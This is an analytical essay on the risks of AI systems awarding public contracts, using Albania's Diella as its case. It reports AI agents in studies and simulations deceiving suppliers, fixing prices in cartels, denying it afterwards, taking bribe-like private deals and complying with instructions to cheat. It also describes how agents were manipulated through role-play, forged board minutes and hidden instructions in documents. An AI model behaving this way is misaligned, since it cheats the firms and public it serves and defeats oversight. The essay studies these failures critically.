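Project Vend tested how well this tendency to refuse holds up when customers want something. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let the shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, choose stock, set prices and talk to customers on the messaging service Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees. In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7.

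Customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes and giving away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When one employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. But Anthropic reported that Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. This pattern is a problem for procurement, because asking an AI to score a bid slightly generously is more like asking for a discount than asking for dangerous instructions.

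For the second phase, the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, gave Claudius better tools for research and stock-keeping, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also added an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Claudius became much better at honest business, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic observed that Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, since both ran on the same underlying model. An AI supervisor adds little protection if it can be persuaded by the same arguments as the AI it supervises.

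Employees could still mislead Claudius with unsupported claims in this phase. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee told Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius accepted the claim and ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected the actual chief executive. The organisers had to restore Cash to the role.

In November 2025, reporters at The Wall Street Journal took over testing. The older version of Claudius followed the rules while only a handful of colleagues could talk to it, but broke them after nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then declared a free-for-all. When another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation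 5 and a live fish, and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

The newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Cash in charge, rejected such requests for a while. Long then supplied a forged PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included fun for the newspaper's staff, along with fake board minutes suspending Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, and after the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted the supposed board decision and everything was free again.

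Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to the newspaper that the long conversations had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, so that it lost track of its goals. The model also had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic sells to the public. For both reasons, the shop was an easier target than a government system should be. A tender also gives less opportunity for manipulation, because a bidder normally submits one file by a deadline and can't keep pleading, whereas Claudius and its customers argued for weeks.

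However, bidders have advantages of their own. They have more to gain, since a public contract can be worth millions and the journalists stood to gain only snacks. Diella also runs on OpenAI's models, which any company can pay to use, so a bidder could try many drafts of its offer on the same or a similar model and submit the one that scores best, which it couldn't do with a human committee. If one draft in a hundred sways the model, a firm that tries a hundred unrelated drafts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. The firm would still have to guess how Diella is configured, but the law requires authorities to publish much of that configuration as award criteria.

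Forgery is easier to guard against than persuasion. A forged tax certificate is useless if the system checks tax records directly, as Rama's plan to draw on public registers would allow. But quality scores depend on claims that no register can confirm, such as that a proposed construction method is sound or that a supplier's team is as experienced as the supplier says.

### Instructions hidden in documents

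A bidder can also put instructions to the software in its bid. An LLM receives its instructions and the documents it assesses as one stretch of text, with no firm barrier between them inside the model. Developers train models to give more weight to the operator's instructions, but a sentence in a document can still steer the reply if it looks like an instruction. A human reader will not see a sentence in white letters on a white page, but software that extracts the text will pass it on to the model.

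Academics tried to manipulate AI reviewers on a small scale in 2025. Peer review resembles a tender in that authors submit documents under published rules, and supposedly impartial evaluators decide which are good enough. Some reviewers had begun to hand the work to an LLM. On 1 July the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found papers with hidden text that asked such tools for a favourable review or told them to leave out weaknesses, according to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025). Crouse (2025), in *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments*, counts 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, mostly in computer science. A commentary, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counts 18.

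One author planned to withdraw the paper. Others defended the practice as a trap. An anonymous professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, called it a counter against "lazy reviewers" who use AI. But the hidden text asked for praise, which helps the author whenever the trap works. The defence would be stronger if the text had asked for something harmless and recognisable, such as an unusual word, that would only expose the reviewer.

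The organisers of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, drew this distinction in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced. They accepted hidden text that only detects the use of an LLM, but treated hidden text that seeks a better review as misconduct, even though their reviewers were not allowed to use LLMs at all. They compared this misconduct to bribing a reviewer, which is wrong even though reviewers are not supposed to take bribes. The comparison fits the formula above rather well, because the author seeks a favourable judgement by improper means, with a line of invisible text in place of B.

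These papers show that educated people with careers to lose will attempt this when they suspect that AI will process their work, but not how many reviews changed as a result. Hidden text is among the easier manipulations to block. An authority can convert each bid into an image and extract the text from that, which removes anything a person could not see. It can also compare the visible page with the extracted text and flag any difference. Neither method catches a visible instruction in a long annex that no human reads.

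### Abuse of power in simulated governments

All these manipulations need an outsider, but an AI office-holder might also misuse its position when nobody has paid, tricked or asked it to. In a harmless example from Project Vend, an employee reported thefts from the fridge, and Claudius tried to recruit the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum.

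In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) used simulated governments to ask whether Klitgaard's view that corruption depends more on incentives and organisation than on bad individuals also holds for LLMs. In each run, 21 to 28 LLM agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a central bank, each with its own objectives, powers and limits. Another program, the game master, passed on messages and determined the results of the agents' actions. Its instructions contained no corrupt events or preferred outcomes.

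The agents worked under one of three authority structures. The "communist" template concentrates power in a small executive and a planning authority. The "socialist" one has an elected government, a parliament, a constitutional court and a formal role for labour organisations. The "federal" one separates the branches of government and includes an audit office, a two-chamber Congress and independent regulators. The labels refer only to these arrangements, not to real countries.

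Another LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the transcripts in 28,112 segments. For each segment it decided whether corruption was present, chose one of 14 categories, stated its confidence, and gave points for abuse of entrusted power, private benefit, concealment and harm. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru then classified whole runs by three measures:

- Governance failure: at least one segment in the run passes the thresholds for corruption of any category.
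- Core corruption: at least one such segment belongs to eight categories of direct abuse, among them bribery, embezzlement, bid rigging and favouritism.
- Severe core corruption: at least one segment in those eight categories also has a severity of 4 or 5 out of 5.

The table gives the percentage of runs that met each measure, in that order.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
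| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 / 75 / 50 | 30 / 30 / 10 | 75 / 41.7 / 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 10 / 10 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 80 / 60 / 40 |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 100 / 70 / 60 | 70 / 50 / 30 | 90 / 60 / 50 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 100 / 90 / 70 | 100 / 80 / 80 | 90 / 70 / 70 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

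Every model had a governance failure in at least one run under every structure. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude from these figures that structure affects corruption more than the choice of model does, unless a model is already at or near 100% under every structure.

The paper's table only partly supports this conclusion. Averaged over the three structures, the rate of governance failure ranges from 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 100% for the two largest Qwen models, a spread of 57 points. Averaged over the six models, it ranges from 68% under the socialist template to 89% under the federal one, a spread of 21 points. Even without the two models that failed in every run, the spread between models (53 points) is larger than the spread between structures (31 points). Structure clearly matters more than model only for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where structure accounts for about 58 points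 and model for 21.

The number of runs is also small. GPT-5 mini had 8, 10 and 12 runs under the three structures, and every other model had 10 under each. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 mini's governance failures runs from 47% to nearly 100% under the communist template and from 7% to 65% under the socialist one, so the two overlap. The evidence of a difference is stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed in one of ten runs under the socialist template and eight of ten under the federal one. A gap that large would rarely happen by chance. The results therefore support the claim that structure affects some models well, but they don't give good support to the claim that structure matters more than the model.

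It is also unclear which feature of a structure makes the difference. The federal template has the most formal oversight, yet it produced about as many failures as the centralised one. The templates also differ in economic system and number of agents. The paper lists further tests that would switch private messages, money transfers and an anti-corruption charter on or off one at a time, but marks them all as not run. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru attribute the Qwen models' results to their greater capability, but GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are far more capable than any of these small models and had the lowest rates.

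The LLM judge also makes errors. To check it, at least three people rated each of 200 randomly chosen segments without seeing its verdicts. A majority of raters agreed with 82% of the judge's flags, and the judge flagged 74% of the segments that a majority considered corrupt. Because it missed more segments than it wrongly flagged, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru regard their rates as slightly conservative. This is reasonable for single segments, but a whole run counts as a failure if one segment is flagged. If the segments were spread evenly over the 180 runs in the table, each run had about 156 of them. A false alarm in one of every 200 segments would then mark more than half of clean runs as failures. The thresholds for confidence and severity should remove many false alarms, but the check on 200 segments did not measure how many.

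The judge may also have counted corruption that no agent committed. One of the rubric's examples of a positive case is a report that fuel smugglers are bribing transport officers. This could be a story event, which an LLM trained on novels and newspapers might well invent when playing a ministry. The experiment is good evidence that LLMs in official roles can act corruptly without an outside briber, but its percentages don't reliably show how often a working procurement system would do so.

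### Pay and elections in a management game

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with exact payoffs, so its results need less interpretation. Five LLM agents receive 20 tokens each per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all five contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one keeps its 20 while the others contribute everything, that agent ends with 45.6 and the others with 25.6. An agent that cheats in this way gains tokens but leaves the group with fewer tokens overall.

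In most versions, one agent is the manager, who sees what each agent gave and can spend tokens to fine or reward agents. The group elects a manager every five rounds, and agents can send public and private messages. Seyedin and colleagues ran twelve experiments with six models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

The experiment on pay is the most relevant to bribery. When the manager had no salary, Claude sent 20 private deal offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round), Qwen sent 12, and the other four models sent none. With a salary of five tokens a round, the rate rose to 23.8 for Claude, 26 for Qwen, 7.2 for Gemini, 4.2 for DeepSeek and 1.4 for Grok, while GPT-4o still sent none. The "private deal" category is meant to cover promises of rewards in return for votes, but some of the examples that Seyedin and colleagues print only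 propose that two agents both contribute more. They had not checked the classification against human judgement.

Secrecy had a smaller effect. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise about their contributions. When punished agents no longer learned who had fined them or why, the three models broke between 2% and 4.3% of their promises. Qwen broke about 21% in both cases. Elections did little to discipline managers. Single-model groups kept their first elected manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 4 of 48, because votes for challengers were split among several candidates.

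These results suggest that both structure and model matter. Grok contributed in 16% of its turns without a manager and in all of them once a manager could punish it. Qwen also contributed more under a manager but kept making false promises. Seyedin and colleagues ran only two to five trials of each set-up and did not report how much the trials varied, so differences of a few percentage points, including most of those for secrecy, could be noise.

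A more basic limit is that every agent was instructed to maximise its own earnings. Nobody would give an AI procurement minister that instruction. But the result does qualify the claim that money has no influence on an LLM. It has none until someone gives the system a goal that money serves, and then several models start to trade favours for a paid office. A goal can have this effect without mentioning personal gain. If an operator instructs a system to save as much public money as possible, the system may pursue savings hard enough to treat the rules on fair dealing as obstacles.

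### Whether newer models close the gaps

Many of the systems described so far are old by the field's standards, and their makers expect later ones to do better. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic argued that better tools and more intelligent models could fix many of the failures, and the second phase partly confirmed this. Several models have since succeeded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they may well be harder to fool with forged minutes.

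Tests of conduct during 2026 show less steady progress. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, trying to earn the highest profit. According to Futurism, in a version where several models compete at the same location, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so.

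In late May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a clear improvement. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often, and the testers found none of the earlier deception. Within weeks they tested Claude Fable 5 and found deception again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model lying to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planning to make a rival dependent on its deliveries. NeuronFeed reported that in other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It described price-fixing as unethical and illegal even in a simulation, then pursued it under the name of market stabilisation. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 set an earnings record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces with competitors and ignoring refunds.

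In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by any of the three models, but all three deceived their suppliers. Each model played six games alone and four against the others. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the most profitable, ending with an average of $14,428.

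In these simulations the models were told to make money, and some of what they did, such as bluffing about a rival's price, is common among human buyers. The results matter here because a procurement minister is also a buyer. A state that invents competing offers or withholds payment cheats the firms it is supposed to treat fairly, even if the savings go to the treasury. The sequence of results also gives an operator little reason to assume that an upgrade will be more honest than the version it replaces, so each new model needs its own test in the configuration in which it will be used.

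Filters, the other proposed remedy, can remove invisible text, block messages that resemble known manipulations and reject documents that contradict a register. But bids are supposed to persuade, so a filter strict enough to delete every passage that might raise a score unfairly would also delete much of what distinguishes a good bid from a bad one.

Penalties can deter some of the remaining manipulation if they fall on the bidder, who does have money and a reputation to lose. The ICML organisers took this approach when they treated the attempt as misconduct, whether or not it could have succeeded. Unlike cash in a wine box, hidden text stays in the file. An authority that keeps the original documents, searches them after the award and bars firms that planted instructions would put p and F back into the calculation. This penalty would not reach a firm that had only tested versions of its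 bid until the model rated one highly, since nothing in the file would look improper.

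## The human choices behind an AI official's decision

A state can search bidders' documents for hidden instructions and ban the firms that planted them. It is harder to guard against the people who set up and run an AI office-holder, because most of the choices that could rig a tender are legitimately theirs to make. Premise 3, that the AI makes the decision, leaves these people out, and so does some of the publicity. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026), published on the website of the public broadcaster RTSH when the Albanian government launched its new procurement model, announced that "Minister Diella" was presenting it. But people designed the model and would still decide much of what determines who wins under it.

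### What to buy, from whom and by what standard

A tender begins with a decision about what to buy. If a government orders a motorway when the region needs a hospital, an honest comparison of road builders won't correct the mistake. A minister whose friends own quarries may want the motorway for that reason.

Officials then set the price limit. Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025) describes how officials in Albania currently ask several companies what the job would cost and take the average. The companies they ask also compete for the contract, so they have a reason to quote high. Suppose a job costs €1 million and every company quotes €1.5 million. The limit becomes €1.5 million, and an evaluator that picks the lowest bid, at €1.45 million, follows every rule but overpays by 45%. An AI could calculate the limit from past contracts instead, but if those prices were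 inflated, the new limit would be too.

Officials also choose the eligibility rules. Albania's Public Procurement Agency has often found authorities setting unnecessary or disproportionate ones, according to Scan TV's *Competition and transparency in tenders*. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors allege that officials demanded security clearances for work that involved no classified information, to keep rivals out. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists eligibility criteria among the things Diella is supposed to help specify. Diella would still work from an official's description of the contract, and an official who writes that the contractor will handle sensitive data has largely decided that a clearance will be required.

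The criteria and their weights come next. The ambulance tender showed that a change of weights can change the winner, and a general formula shows exactly where that happens:

Score = w × quality + (1 − w) × 100 × lowest price / price

Here w is the share of the score that depends on quality. Firm A bids 100 and earns 70 points for quality. Firm B bids 125 and earns 92. A has the lowest price, so it gets 100 points for price, while B gets 80. If w is 0.3, A's total is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100, or 91.

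| Weight on quality (w) | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 | 83.6 | A |
| 0.5 | 85 | 86 | B |
| 0.7 | 79 | 88.4 | B |

The firms tie when w is about 0.48, so the person who chose w decided the winner. The evaluator is honest throughout. It reads both bids correctly, gives the same quality points each time and does the sum without error.

Publishing the weights in advance stops an official from picking a convenient number after seeing the offers. This safeguard works when nobody can predict who will bid or what they will offer. But officials who buy the same service every few years usually know that one firm is cheap and another is expensive but good, so they can guess which side of 0.48 helps their favourite.

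An eligibility rule can exclude a bidder outright. If the authority requires a minimum turnover that A does not have, B wins at any weight, including w = 0, where only price counts.

Whoever rules on a firm's eligibility can also change which of its rivals wins, even if that firm has no chance itself. With w at 0.45, A beats B by 86.5 points to 85.4. Suppose firm C is then admitted, asking 80 and earning only 20 points for quality. C has the lowest price, so A's price points fall to 80 and B's to 64, and the gap between them on price shrinks from 20 points to 16. B then wins with 76.6 points to A's 75.5, and C comes last with 64.

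### Data, models and updates

An evaluator also depends on the information it receives. In the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, Rama says that officials will no longer be able to manipulate firms' documents because Diella itself will collect the data from public registers. That would stop an official from pretending to lose a certificate, but it would move the opportunity for manipulation to the people who maintain the registers. A false tax debt in a central register could exclude a firm from every tender in the country until somebody corrects it, while a forged or missing certificate affects only one tender.

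The choice of model also matters. Quality points are judgements, and two LLMs can score the same construction plan differently. In the tender above, with w at 0.5, B wins by one point. If the operator installs an update that gives B 89 points for quality instead of 92, B's total drops to 84.5 and A wins. Neither version has to be biased or wrong, since competent human evaluators often differ by three points. But an operator who can try the bids on both versions before deciding which to use can choose the winner.

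An operator may not need a second version, because an LLM's answers vary and running the same version again can change the result of a close tender. If each run has an even chance of favouring B, an operator who can run the evaluation up to five times and keep any one of the results has a 97% chance of getting the one B wants. Somebody has to decide in advance how many runs there will be and how to combine their results.

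### Overrides, exemptions and the off switch

According to McCarthy Tétrault, a human procurement expert will review Diella's recommendation at each stage before it becomes official. The power to correct the system's errors also lets the expert reject sound recommendations. A corrupt expert would need to do this only rarely, for example by overriding three recommendations in a hundred, if those three were for the largest contracts.

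Some contracts may never reach the system. Most countries allow simpler procedures for small purchases, and the buying authority usually estimates the value itself. In 2011 Hungary allowed its authorities to skip open auctions for goods and services with an expected value below 25 million forints, then about $90,000. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that contract values bunched at this threshold, a sign that buyers were adjusting them to avoid auctions. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) found the same bunching in Czech construction contracts, and it moved when reforms changed the thresholds. If a government sends only contracts above a certain value to an AI, it should expect many contracts just below that value. The AI's record could show no corruption even if those contracts were corrupt, because it would not include them.

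The operator can also switch the system off. The best-known example is Zero Trust, a Chinese system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. It looked for signs of corruption among officials, but did not hold an office or award contracts. Chen reported on it for the South China Morning Post in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, several years before Diella existed.

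Zero Trust could search more than 150 protected government databases. It mapped officials' family and social ties and looked for events such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in a relative's name. It then estimated the probability of corruption and alerted the authorities if the figure exceeded a set threshold. From 2012 until Chen's report, it helped catch 8,721 government employees engaging in misconduct, including embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

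The authorities limited the experiment to 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area, which were relatively poor and far from the centres of power. A researcher on the programme told Chen that the aim was to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats, especially the most powerful. Even so, the researchers said that Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county in Hunan province had decommissioned the system. An official in Ningxiang, which still used it, spoke of "enormous pressure".

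Officials may have turned the system off because it worked too well, as the headline suggests, but the evidence comes mostly from people who helped to build it, and the local governments did not reply to questions. Officials also had reasonable objections. No law or regulation authorised a computer to search such sensitive databases, and the system was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions. Chen does not say how many people it wrongly flagged. Whatever the motive, local governments had the power to end the surveillance of their own staff, and some did.

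China's central government has since returned to the idea. In 2026 its economic planning agency and seven other agencies issued guidelines on AI in public tendering, as reported in The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. The guidelines call for tools that flag irregular documents, look for bid-rigging and supervise the committees that judge bids. The article also describes a case from Zhejiang province, where AI flagged several projects and investigators then found that an administrator, Feng Jiang, had taken bribes to pay off committee members. A court sentenced him to two and a half years. The software has a more limited role than a minister, because it only produces leads for human investigators. Orders from Beijing may make it harder for a county to opt out, although Beijing then decides whom the software monitors.

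### One configurer instead of twenty officials

Human evaluators, like an AI, work with budgets, rules and criteria that other people chose. Replacing the evaluators with an AI changes how many people a corrupt firm has to win over.

Suppose a firm bribes 20 procurement officials to win contracts from 20 authorities, and each bribe has an independent 5% chance of detection. The chance that all 20 go unnoticed is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. If a single system evaluates all the tenders, the firm can instead bribe the one person who configures it, with a 95% chance of going unnoticed. To make that one bribe as risky as the 20, investigators would have to raise the chance of catching it from 5% to 64%.

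The single bribe may also be cheaper. The official in the bribery example would accept anything above €40,000, so bribing 20 such officials would cost more than €800,000. The person who configures the AI knows what the favour is worth and can probably demand a larger bribe than one ordinary official could, but has no need to demand 20 times as much.

The calculation assumes that the firm wants all 20 contracts. A firm that wants only one has to bribe one person under either arrangement, and with 20 officials it can look for the one easiest to bribe. A single system should therefore leave fewer small opportunities for corruption but make the largest one more valuable.

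One configuration is also easier to audit than 20 people. An auditor cannot replay an official's thoughts, but can compare this month's instructions with last month's, see who changed the weights, and run old bids through the system again with the firms' names removed. If the auditor looks closely enough, the 5% in the example could rise considerably. For this to work, somebody outside the operator's control must receive the configuration, the history of changes and the original bids. Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement* reports that Rama has answered worries about manipulation of the algorithm by guaranteeing that Diella will be fully auditable and traceable at every step. But if only the operator can read these records, the person most likely to have altered the system also controls the evidence.

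### Why an opaque system suits corrupt insiders

Kayser-Bril describes a kind of collusion in which a firm submits an inflated bid, an official accepts it, and the firm returns part of the money. He quotes a former Marseille gangster, Émile Diaz, who called public tenders a "money fountain". The scheme is risky for the official, who has to favour the firm personally and leave a decision that others can question. An AI evaluator removes much of this risk if insiders can adjust it and nobody outside can examine it.

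AlgorithmWatch, which published Kayser-Bril's argument, investigates the use of algorithms in public life. His argument needs some adjustment for Diella. He mentions poisoned training data, but a corrupt official in Tirana would find it hard to interfere with the training of OpenAI's models. The official could much more easily change the instructions, the criteria or the choice of registers. Kayser-Bril's claim that tampering would leave no trace holds only if the operator keeps no logs or can edit them. He also notes that Rama is innocent until proven guilty.

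The Chinese case illustrates why corrupt officials have reason to switch off an AI that watches them, but they have equally good reason to keep one that they control and others cannot inspect. An AI minister's staying in office is therefore weak evidence of its honesty. Kayser-Bril would not be surprised if Diella lasted longer than most other AI politicians.

### Orders that a person might refuse

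A corrupt minister who wants to fix a tender usually needs help from subordinates, and any of them may refuse or go to a prosecutor. Replacing them with an AI removes that risk unless the AI refuses too. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments that tested whether people ask for more cheating when a machine will carry it out, and whether machines obey such requests more readily than people do.

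The basic task was simple. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning one US cent for every point they reported, so a false six paid better than a true two. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or handed the reporting to a simple program. They instructed the program in one of three ways:

- writing a rule for each result, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6"
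- choosing a set of example reports for the program to learn from, which could be honest, partly false or all sixes
- setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"

Of those who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among people who wrote rules, about 50% among those who chose examples, and about 15% among those who set the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were honest at almost the same rates. Köbis and colleagues explain that the vaguer methods let people obtain a lie without explicitly asking for one, which makes lying feel less wrong.

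All three methods have equivalents in procurement. A minister who wants a particular builder to win could write that as a rule, but the rule would be incriminating. The minister could more comfortably train the system on past awards, many of which went to that builder, or give it a broad goal such as supporting reliable national companies. The experiments suggest that many people who would not write the rule would accept a vaguer method.

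In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. Köbis and colleagues paid another 975 people to act as the human agents and follow the instructions. The machine agents were four LLMs: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the machines were more likely to obey. When told to cheat as much as possible, Llama complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%, while many of the human agents reported honestly and gave up the reward.

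A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare it and pay 35% to the Red Cross. LLMs complied less often than in the die task but still followed about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the LLMs refuse. General reminders about honesty had little effect on three of the four models. An explicit ban on misreporting this particular result, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. This helps if different people write the ban and give the system its orders. In an AI ministry, the operator may do both, and can delete the ban before giving the order.

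These results do not transfer directly to a government. The stakes were a few cents, and the human agents were strangers on the internet who could refuse without losing a career. A civil servant who depends on the salary may be more obedient. Köbis and colleagues also point out that instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than a spoken request to a colleague. The four models are now old, and newer ones may well refuse more often.

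Better refusals would not solve the main problem, however, because an instruction to set w at 0.7 does not look dishonest. To object, an evaluator would have to know why the minister wants that number. A person in the office may have heard that the minister's brother-in-law owns firm B, while an LLM has only the information about the case that the operator and the documents provide.

But not every official is a potential whistleblower. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors suspect the agency's own leaders of helping to rig tenders, and replacing an official who takes part in such a scheme removes no safeguard. The more officials who would have refused to take part, the more a state loses by automating evaluation.

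### Whether less discretion means less corruption

According to Premise 1, corruption comes from officials' private interests, weakness and prejudice. If those are the only causes, replacing officials' choices with an AI's decisions or with fixed rules should make procurement less corrupt. Economists have tested fixed rules in several countries, with conflicting results.

The Hungarian reform supports the premise. After 2011, authorities buying below the threshold could invite firms of their choice, provided they invited at least three. The share of contracts awarded this way rose from about 3.5% to more than half. *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2017), an early version of the study, estimated that the extra discretion raised prices by 6% to 8% and lowered the productivity of the winning firms by 10% to 12%. The published version also finds higher prices and less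 productive winners, and adds that firms connected to the governing party benefited. In the 2017 simulations, however, the best policy was to keep some discretion, with a threshold of around 6 million forints, roughly a quarter of the actual one. Buyers who shrank their contracts to avoid an auction tended to choose less productive firms, so a low threshold reduced the share of spending that went to such firms. This benefit outweighed the harm from the extra discretion.

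Studies of Italian public works disagree about the effects of giving officials more discretion. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (2018) examined a reform that gave municipal officials more freedom and found a pattern like Hungary's. More contracts went to firms with a local politician among their administrators or shareholders, and the winners were less productive. But *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, which compared Italian contracts on either side of a value threshold, found that discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly but did not worsen the results and may have improved them. Repeated awards alone do not show whether officials chose a firm out of cronyism or because it finishes on time.

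Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2020), in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, obtained a confidential list of people whom Italy's domestic intelligence agency suspected of corruption and other crimes, and matched it to more than 200,000 auctions for roads and public buildings between 2000 and 2016. Firms under investigation for corruption won 17% of the contracts. Negotiated procedures, in which officials choose whom to invite, were no more likely than open auctions to be won by such a firm, except when officials invited fewer bidders than the law required. In those cases, the chance of an investigated winner was 1.9 percentage points higher.

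Officials under suspicion were 2.9 percentage points more likely to use a type of auction associated in the study with investigated winners. So character matters, as premise 1 implies, but so does opportunity, which competition seems to have kept small in these data. When Italy raised the value limit for negotiated procedures, their share grew from 10% of auctions in 2006 to 60% in 2012. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that this increased the number of investigated winners by only 0.05%, while the added discretion reduced delays by 14%. These are correlations, and investigated winners may not be guilty, but the results give little support to the idea that discretion is corrupt in itself.

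In an experiment in Pakistan, the economist Oriana Bandiera and her colleagues varied how much freedom procurement officers had. According to Decarolis and colleagues, they found that prices fell when decisions moved from the officers' monitors to the officers themselves. Stricter control had been costing the state money there.

*Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (Bosio, Djankov and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. It compared many countries and found no overall correlation between how strict procurement laws were and the results. Stricter laws went with better results only where the public sector had low capacity. In the paper's model, a capable administration uses discretion to exclude poor bidders, and strict rules prevent this. This fits the case for automation, since the states that promise AI ministers tend to be those whose officials the public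 does not trust. It does not reconcile all the single-country studies, because the Italian ones disagree with each other.

An AI evaluator also differs somewhat from a strict rule. The strictest rule is to take the lowest price, which needs no AI. An LLM becomes useful when the authority also wants to score quality, which requires a formula with a weight w. In Italy, auctions that scored both quality and price were 1 percentage point more likely to go to an investigated firm than auctions decided on price alone, although they also had smaller cost overruns. An AI could do the scoring, where a human evaluator might cheat, but somebody would still choose the criteria and the weights. A state with low capacity has the most to gain from removing its evaluators' discretion, but it is also likely to have the fewest people able to check how the remaining officials configure the AI.

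## Whether an AI official is unbiased and tireless

An AI evaluator can score bids unfairly even if nobody tricks it and its operator is honest. Premise 2 is that an AI has no prejudices or weaknesses, but "unbiased" can mean several things, and a system can be unbiased in one sense and not in others.

### Personal stake, equal treatment and values

An evaluator has no personal stake if it gains nothing from the result. It treats like cases alike if it gives the same score to two bids that offer the same thing, regardless of who wrote them or which it reads first. It is neutral between values if it takes no side on whether the public should want, for example, lower prices or more local jobs.

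Diella has no cousins and no salary, so it has less personal stake in its decisions than any human official. But a system with no personal stake can still be biased. A spam filter, for example, can block one firm's emails more often than another's even though it has no stake in either business. "LLMs reflect society; they have biases," the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia said in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025). He added that assuming a machine has no biases implies that people must submit to it.

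An LLM needs biases, in the widest sense of the word. *AI biases as asymmetries* points out that these models work only because they have learned asymmetries from their data, such as which words tend to occur together. An evaluator with no asymmetries would give a safe bridge design and a dangerous one the same score. A test of equal treatment therefore has to vary something that should make no difference, such as the order of the bids, and check whether the scores change.

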